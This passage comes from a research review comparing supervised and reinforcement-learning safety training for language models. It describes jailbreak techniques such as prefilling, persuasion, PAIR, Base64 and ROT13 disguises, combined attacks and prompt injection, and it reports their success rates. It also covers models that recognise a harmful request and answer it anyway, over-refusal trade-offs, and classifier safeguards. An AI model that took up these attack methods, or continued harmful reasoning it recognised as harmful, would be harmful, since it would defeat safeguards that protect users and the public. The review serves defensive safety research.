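STAR-1 may also suit some models better than others. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two models on it and measured their safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.39 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, so the dataset resembles the distilled model's own output. Jia and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text, and it was higher for the distilled model. Granite also started out safer, which left it less room to improve.

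The usual contrast between SFT and RL is less clear when SFT uses text that the model could easily have written itself. Such training is off-policy by definition, but it may take the model through many of the same prefixes as RL. Jia and colleagues found that RL on STAR-1's prompts improved the distilled model's safety and mathematics, while SFT improved its safety and left its mathematics about the same.

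### Consistency training with the same prompt pairs

The comparisons so far change both the training signal and the source of the text. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* uses no reward and compares Irpan and colleagues' consistency training, which uses SFT, with an on-policy version. Both train on the same 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised form.

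In the SFT version, the original model refuses the plain request, and training makes it reproduce that refusal when it sees the disguise. In the on-policy version, the model in training (the student) writes its own response *y* to the disguised request $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees the plain request *x* and assigns a probability to each token of the same response. Training tries to reduce the difference

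$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student gives an agreeable first word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001. Then δ is about 6.4, and training pushes the word's probability down sharply. If the student starts a refusal with probability 0.3 and the teacher would have done so with probability 0.95, δ is about −1.2, and training makes the refusal more likely.

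On a fixed set of new disguised requests, the SFT and on-policy versions did about equally well. Before training, between 32% and 38% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Afterwards, the success rates for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b were 0%, 4% and 0% with SFT and 0%, 0% and 1% with on-policy training. With about 100 requests per model, these differences between the two versions are too small to show that either is better.

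The difference between SFT and on-policy training was larger against an adaptive attacker. The researchers used RL to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had eight sessions for each harmful request, with up to five attempts per session, and saw the defended model's replies between attempts. The paper's main text reports that the attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests against the two Qwen3 models after SFT, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The appendix gives higher figures for SFT, 16.9% and 12.0%, and nearly the same figures for on-policy training. The attacker failed against both versions of gpt-oss-20b.

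The discrepancy matters most for Qwen3-8B. The test had 83 requests, so the main text's figures amount to about three successes versus one, a difference that could easily be chance. The appendix figures amount to ten versus one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The advantage for Qwen3-4B is convincing with either set of figures.

#### An overtrained baseline

Differences in the training settings weaken the comparison. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training. It also used only one response per request, while on-policy training on the Qwen3 models sampled eight responses each time a request came up.

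SFT also badly damaged the models' other abilities. On gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after SFT, but only to 88.4% after on-policy training. A model this damaged may resist every attack because it can no longer write a useful answer to anything. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 points on the same problems under both methods. A gentler SFT run might have preserved more ability and perhaps also generalized better to new disguises.

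Supervised and reinforcement learning gave similar results on the fixed attacks, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that it makes no difference whether the model practises on its own responses. SFT on one refusal per disguise may teach the model to recognize the disguises it has seen, while on-policy training corrects whatever the model currently tends to write. However, the attacker's prompts resembled the training disguises in style, so the result concerns new variations on a familiar type of attack.

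### Self-generated data and on-policy supervision

Training a model on its own text is on-policy only if the current version of the model wrote that text. Refusals the model writes before training begins match its own style, but they become out of date as soon as training changes the model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares training on such refusals with on-policy training in five small reasoning models, using prompts from the same collection.

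The SFT method, ThinkSafe, prompts the model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on the responses that a safety classifier approves. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers without an instruction to refuse, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a passage about safety in its prompt. For harmless requests, a different passage encourages the teacher to help.

Fu and colleagues attacked the trained models with four methods from HarmBench. These are the attack success rates averaged over the five models:

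| Attack | Before | ThinkSafe (SFT) | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Persuasion | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% |

Prefilling became less successful on every model, and on two of them it never worked. The averages for the other attacks barely changed. PAIR worked less well on two models and better on three. Peng and colleagues' plain RL models showed a similar pattern compared with their SFT models, improving greatly on prefilled reasoning but inconsistently on disguised prompts. Two quite different kinds of on-policy training therefore mainly improved how the models handled a bad response prefix, as the output drift explanation predicts.

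At least one human-written jailbreak worked against Qwen3-8B on 90.6% of requests after SFT, compared with 61.6% after self-distillation. The averages don't show this improvement because individual jailbreaks rarely succeeded under either method, but an attacker could try many of them on each request.

The rate of harmful answers to plain and disguised requests without these attacks fell on four of the five models, and by 4.7 percentage points on average. Self-distillation also damaged the models' reasoning less. Wrongful refusals became less common on four models, but on Qwen3-1.7B they rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. That model also had the largest fall in harmful answers, so some of its improvement may come from general caution.

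#### How far the teacher can help

The teacher can correct only the continuations it identifies as bad. Fu and colleagues found that its predictions differed most from the untrained model's over the first ten tokens, and that the difference faded after about thirty. They also tried 30 safety passages and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. Passages that did so more often produced safer models after training. They used the best one, which may have guided self-distillation better than the standard refusal instruction guided ThinkSafe.

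*EOPSA* measures how often the teacher can reach a safe ending after the untrained model has written an unsafe beginning. The longer the beginning, the less often the teacher succeeds. The teacher is a copy of the model with a reminder in its prompt, and it still tends to continue what has already been written. Training on late tokens can then teach the student to follow a teacher that has itself drifted. EOPSA therefore keeps the practice responses short at first and lengthens them only as far as the teacher can still bring enough of them to a safe ending.

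Training with a reward may have an advantage here, because RECAP and Self-ReSET don't need a model that can already reliably recover from a long unsafe prefix. They need only an occasional safe ending among the 16 attempts, which the reward then makes more common. If no attempt ends safely, the model learns nothing from that case either.

### What else changes with the method

Most of these experiments change both the loss function and the source of the text, so an improvement over SFT could come from either. SFT trains a model to match one fixed response, self-distillation supplies a target at every token, and RL gives a single score to a complete answer. The comparison between plain RL and RECAP is the best controlled available because both use the same loss and reward, but it tests the effect of bad prefixes rather than the effect of replacing SFT.

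Saying that SFT and RL used "the same data" can also be misleading. In Peng and colleagues' study, the SFT models had fixed responses to copy, and the quality of those responses limits what SFT can achieve. RL used only the prompts but sampled 16 responses to each, so one pass through the 5,000 prompts could involve as many as 80,000 responses.

The choice of reward can matter more than the choice between SFT and plain RL. When Peng and colleagues replaced the continuous safety score with a pass-or-fail label, RECAP's WildJailbreak score fell from 88.8 to 82.2 and its Fortress score from 86.8 to 78.3. A model trained with RL could also learn to score well on the reward classifier without becoming safer. Human raters checked 250 responses and rated as safe 82.0% of those from plain RL and 92.8% of those from RECAP, close to the automated judge's figures. RECAP's advantage over plain RL is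 therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the judge, but the raters did not assess the SFT model.

RECAP's models answered at least as many harmless requests as those trained by plain RL, so more frequent refusal doesn't explain its gains. Practice with overcautious reasoning probably helped the models keep answering harmless requests. When Peng and colleagues used bad prefixes only on harmful requests, the model answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests if a quarter of the harmful requests had prefixes, but 89.8% if all of them did.

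None of the models trained in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues found the largest overall safety gains on two of the smallest. On Qwen3-8B, which already did well after SFT, harmful answers rose from 1.1% to 1.9% with self-distillation, but Zhang and colleagues found large gains from Self-ReSET on the same model when they tested it with jailbreaks. A larger model with thorough safety training would write far fewer unsafe passages during RL, so Self-ReSET's buffer would be nearly empty on plainly worded prompts. RECAP could still supply such a model with bad prefixes, if they were convincing enough to mislead it some of the time.

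## Failures that neither training method removes

SFT can directly teach refusals only for the kinds of prompt that someone has collected. RL also needs collected prompts, and it needs the model to respond to them in more than one way, because it learns by comparing better responses with worse ones.

Training a model to refuse one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, resisted nearly every persona that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023. But it answered 47% of harmful requests when they appeared in a series of unrelated requests, and 59% when the prompt split up the sensitive words.

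### When every response earns the same reward

Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer earns 0, and the model refuses a certain harmful prompt with probability *p*. Since DAPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, the chance that a group of *G* responses is useful is

$$P(\text{useful}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of refusal | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 |
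|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If an unfamiliar prompt gets a refusal 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains one only about 8% of the time. Larger groups don't reduce the number of responses needed, because finding one refusal still takes about 100 on average. In the Self-ReSET experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran plain RL through its prompts six times with 16 responses each, or 96 responses per prompt. At a constant refusal rate of 1%, a prompt would have a 62% chance of producing at least one refusal to learn from. At 0.1%, the chance would be 9%.

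The difficulty is mostly in getting the first refusals. When one response in a group of eight is a refusal, DAPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the seven harmful answers about −0.38, so a single refusal can have a large effect. Once the refusal rate reaches 10%, more than half the groups provide a training signal. SFT can raise the rate to that level, but only if its examples are close enough to the prompt for the refusals to carry over. RL on other prompts can also help, as when training on plainly worded requests made models more resistant to disguised ones.

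A graded safety score breaks the ties, but if all eight responses comply, there is no refusal to reward and the score can only favour the least harmful response. DAPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so it can turn small differences between harmful answers into large updates.

The bottom rows of the table show the opposite problem. A model that nearly always refuses gets little practice at recovering from a harmful prefix, and plain RL doesn't reinforce the recoveries it does make. If one response begins to comply and then stops, its final answer is safe and earns the same reward as the seven ordinary refusals in its group, so DAPO drops the group. If the response continues to a harmful answer, DAPO applies the same penalty to every token in it, including the opening. The model can avoid that penalty by opening this way less often, without learning to stop. RECAP and Self-ReSET avoid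 the problem by starting the whole group from the same bad prefix, so that the rewards for recoveries are compared with those for failures.

### When there is no good response to copy

On-policy consistency training can correct the model even when every response in a group is harmful, because the teacher scores each token. But it requires a plain version of the prompt that the model already refuses. Some requests don't have one, including technical questions that are harmful only because of who is asking and plans that someone spreads over several conversations.

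Developers can sometimes supply the good behaviour themselves. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* also describes training models to give safety warnings by putting a relevant safety fact in the teacher's prompt but not the student's. This method requires someone to know which fact is relevant.

### Unsafe reasoning that is hard to recognize

Recovery training assumes that the model can tell when its reasoning has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attack that supplies reasoning in the style of DeepSeek R1, the model that both tested models had learned to imitate. The reasoning gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. The table shows how often each model still gave a safe answer:

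| Training | DS-Qwen-7B | DS-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Plain RL | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| RECAP | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5% | 37.0% |

The STAR-1 models had answered nearly all direct requests safely on one standard test. Self-ReSET did much better than the other methods here, but it still failed on most of the requests.

This happens partly because the model has difficulty recovering from any long passage of unsafe reasoning. After a full passage of its own reasoning that was more openly unsafe, DS-Llama-8B gave a safe answer 63.4% of the time when trained with Self-ReSET and 22.0% with plain RL. Both rates were much lower when the harm was hard to recognize. The two tests used different requests, so the drop only roughly measures how much disguising the harm adds to the difficulty.

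Self-ReSET's guard model also misses many unsafe passages, so the main model is never trained to recover from them. Requiring five suspicious tokens in a row instead of two raised the misses from 904 to 990 and reduced the false alarms only from 104 to 81. Zhang and colleagues suggest using detectors that read the main model's internal representations.

It isn't clear whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it and continued, because the experiment didn't measure their activations. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models often described a request as harmful and then answered it, a failure that better detection alone would not fix.

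### Combined techniques

Combined attacks are harder to cover in training than single ones. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, the strongest combination succeeded against GPT-4 on 94% of 32 requests that developers already knew from their own safety testing. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3.

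An attacker can also switch techniques when one fails. In the larger set, at least one of the three leading attacks worked on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude. In the smaller set, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on every request to both models.

Ten techniques can form 1,023 different combinations, so developers can't collect examples of them all. In these tests, refusals learned on individual techniques often did not carry over to combinations, so training on each technique separately isn't enough. Claude resisted a compliant opening by itself, but usually not when the prompt also used Base64 and included rules against refusing. RL may not solve this either, because when a combination almost always works, there are few refusals to reward.

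### The argument that scale cannot help

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not solve either of the problems they identified. If safety competes with other goals in the training objective, a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. New abilities also let a model follow new kinds of prompt, as GPT-4 could with prompts written in Base64. They suggested that a later model might also learn to follow prompts in ROT13.

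Models did gain that ability, but in OpenAI's published example, o1 decoded a harmful ROT13 request and refused it. This benefit of scaling deserves more weight in the argument. A more capable model can read more disguised requests, but it can also recognize more of the harmful content in them, which helps if training connects that recognition to refusal.

The newest models are harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model without the classifiers that protect the public product. Astra had high refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity written by attacking models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. In that test, one unsafe answer in any of the allowed attempts counts as a failure. These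 attackers were also absent from training and differed considerably from those used in it.

The fixed prompts make Astra's lead look larger than it is, because OpenAI chose them to break its earlier models. If the company built its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks the same way, Astra's improvement on that set is overstated too. The adaptive test is better evidence of general robustness.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, found a similar pattern when it measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But prompt injection differs from a user's own harmful request, and the safeguards may account for part of the difference between the models.

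OpenAI credits the improvement against jailbreaks to new robustness training. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' argument, which was about scale alone. It's unclear how much scale contributed, since Astra is also more capable than its predecessors.

A comparison within one model separates the two better. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests by a team that has worked with most of the leading developers, including on GPT-5. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably enough to get a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges. Davies reports that finding one on the same model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Model size can't explain that gap. Davies attributes it to developers' investment in protecting a few topics, though some of that protection may have been in classifiers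 and not in the model.

The team eventually broke every leading model it tested. Those tests predate the 2026 models, but 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks, more recently found that 130 of those in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is probably too low, because testing was cut short when access was suspended. 0DIN also quotes Anthropic's suspicion that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider."

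Progress has also been uneven. Automated search succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, partly because the newer model answered more prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to prefilling and to harmful system prompts. Evidently, a developer can improve how a model handles requests without improving how it continues a response that has already begun badly.

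Wei and colleagues were right that capable models would remain vulnerable, but it doesn't follow that each new model must be easier to break than the last.

### Theoretical limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of this training can be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved component, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

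$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α is the share of the bad component before any prompt, and safety training can make it very small. But each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad component raises the odds that the rest of the text will come from that component. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$ on average, the odds after *n* sentences are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, so a long enough prompt will make the bad component likely however small α is.

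The theorem guarantees that such a prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where ε sets how closely the model's average behaviour must approach that of the bad component. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component much rarer adds little to the length. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20. With β at 5, making the bad component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

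Similar results hold for three other protections:

- A fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length in proportion to its own length.
- Choosing the best of *n* responses adds only $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences. For 64 responses and a β of 5, that is less than one sentence.
- In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

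Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in a model trained with RLHF than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (smaller α) but also more distinct (larger β), in which case log(1/α) would have to grow fivefold just to keep the attacker's prompt the same length.

#### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires the bad component to have nonzero weight, to behave badly after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good component however long the text gets. The first condition is easy to accept, since training with a penalty for departing from the reference model never reduces a probability to zero. The second is much stronger, because a model that gives harmful answers only to requests disguised in certain ways might have no component that behaves badly after every prompt.

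The theorem also treats the prompt and the response as one continuous text, so a badly behaved prompt is evidence that a badly behaved response will follow. But chat models use markers to separate the user's words from their own, so training could in principle teach a model to ignore this evidence in the user's turn. The theorem's conditions would then fail. Su and colleagues' argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable also depends on its assumptions.

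The experiments support the mechanism but can't confirm the assumptions. Nobody knows how to extract the true components of a language model, so Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. But the experiments covered two attitudes, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Giving accurate instructions for a dangerous task also requires knowledge, and no prompt can bring out knowledge the model doesn't have.

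Under the theorem, safety training can still be useful, and some attacks may need long prompts. Smaller values of α and β both lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, and a limit on prompt length could in theory block the attack. The result also applies only to the model's own output, so a separate classifier could block the prompt or the answer even when the model would comply.

### Measures outside refusal training

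Developers now rely on such classifiers for their most dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. The products therefore differ because of safeguards around the model, not further refusal training.

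When the safeguards flag a request, the user may get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the first version of Fable passed queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the affected requests were harmless.

Anthropic accepts some wrongly blocked requests deliberately. It sets a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to block, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more disguised harmful requests, but also more innocent ones. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier acted in 4% of sessions, at least 39 of every 40 interventions would affect harmless sessions. Fable 5.1 makes fewer of these errors than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still act more often than those on Claude Opus 5.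 Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Updating a classifier is also quicker than retraining a model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after its suspension, it had a new classifier aimed at a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is for a known attack and does not show how well the classifier handles new variations.

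A classifier can help whichever explanation of the original failure is correct. One that reads the prompt can catch kinds of request that refusal training missed. One that reads the output can stop a harmful answer after it has begun, so it doesn't matter whether the cause was an unfamiliar prompt, a conflict between goals or a bad prefix. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

$$P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

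If the model complies with 5% of disguised requests and the classifier misses 2% of the resulting answers, 0.1% of the requests succeed. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier. If the classifier instead misses 40% of the model's answers to these requests, 2% of the requests succeed.

Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request written in it. A classifier that reads the model's own activations can help narrow this gap, because it can use whatever information the model has extracted from the request. OpenAI began using this method with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

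OpenAI also looks for misuse after the fact and limits access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests. This combines both approaches, since the trained boundary that applies depends on information about the account.

Prefilling is simpler to prevent, because a company that runs its own model can stop users from writing the start of the reply or the reasoning. This restores the protection that comes from the model rarely beginning badly on its own, but it doesn't prevent self-jailbreaking.

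None of these measures protects an open model that someone runs on their own computer. That person can leave out the classifiers and write any opening they like. They can also remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues did.
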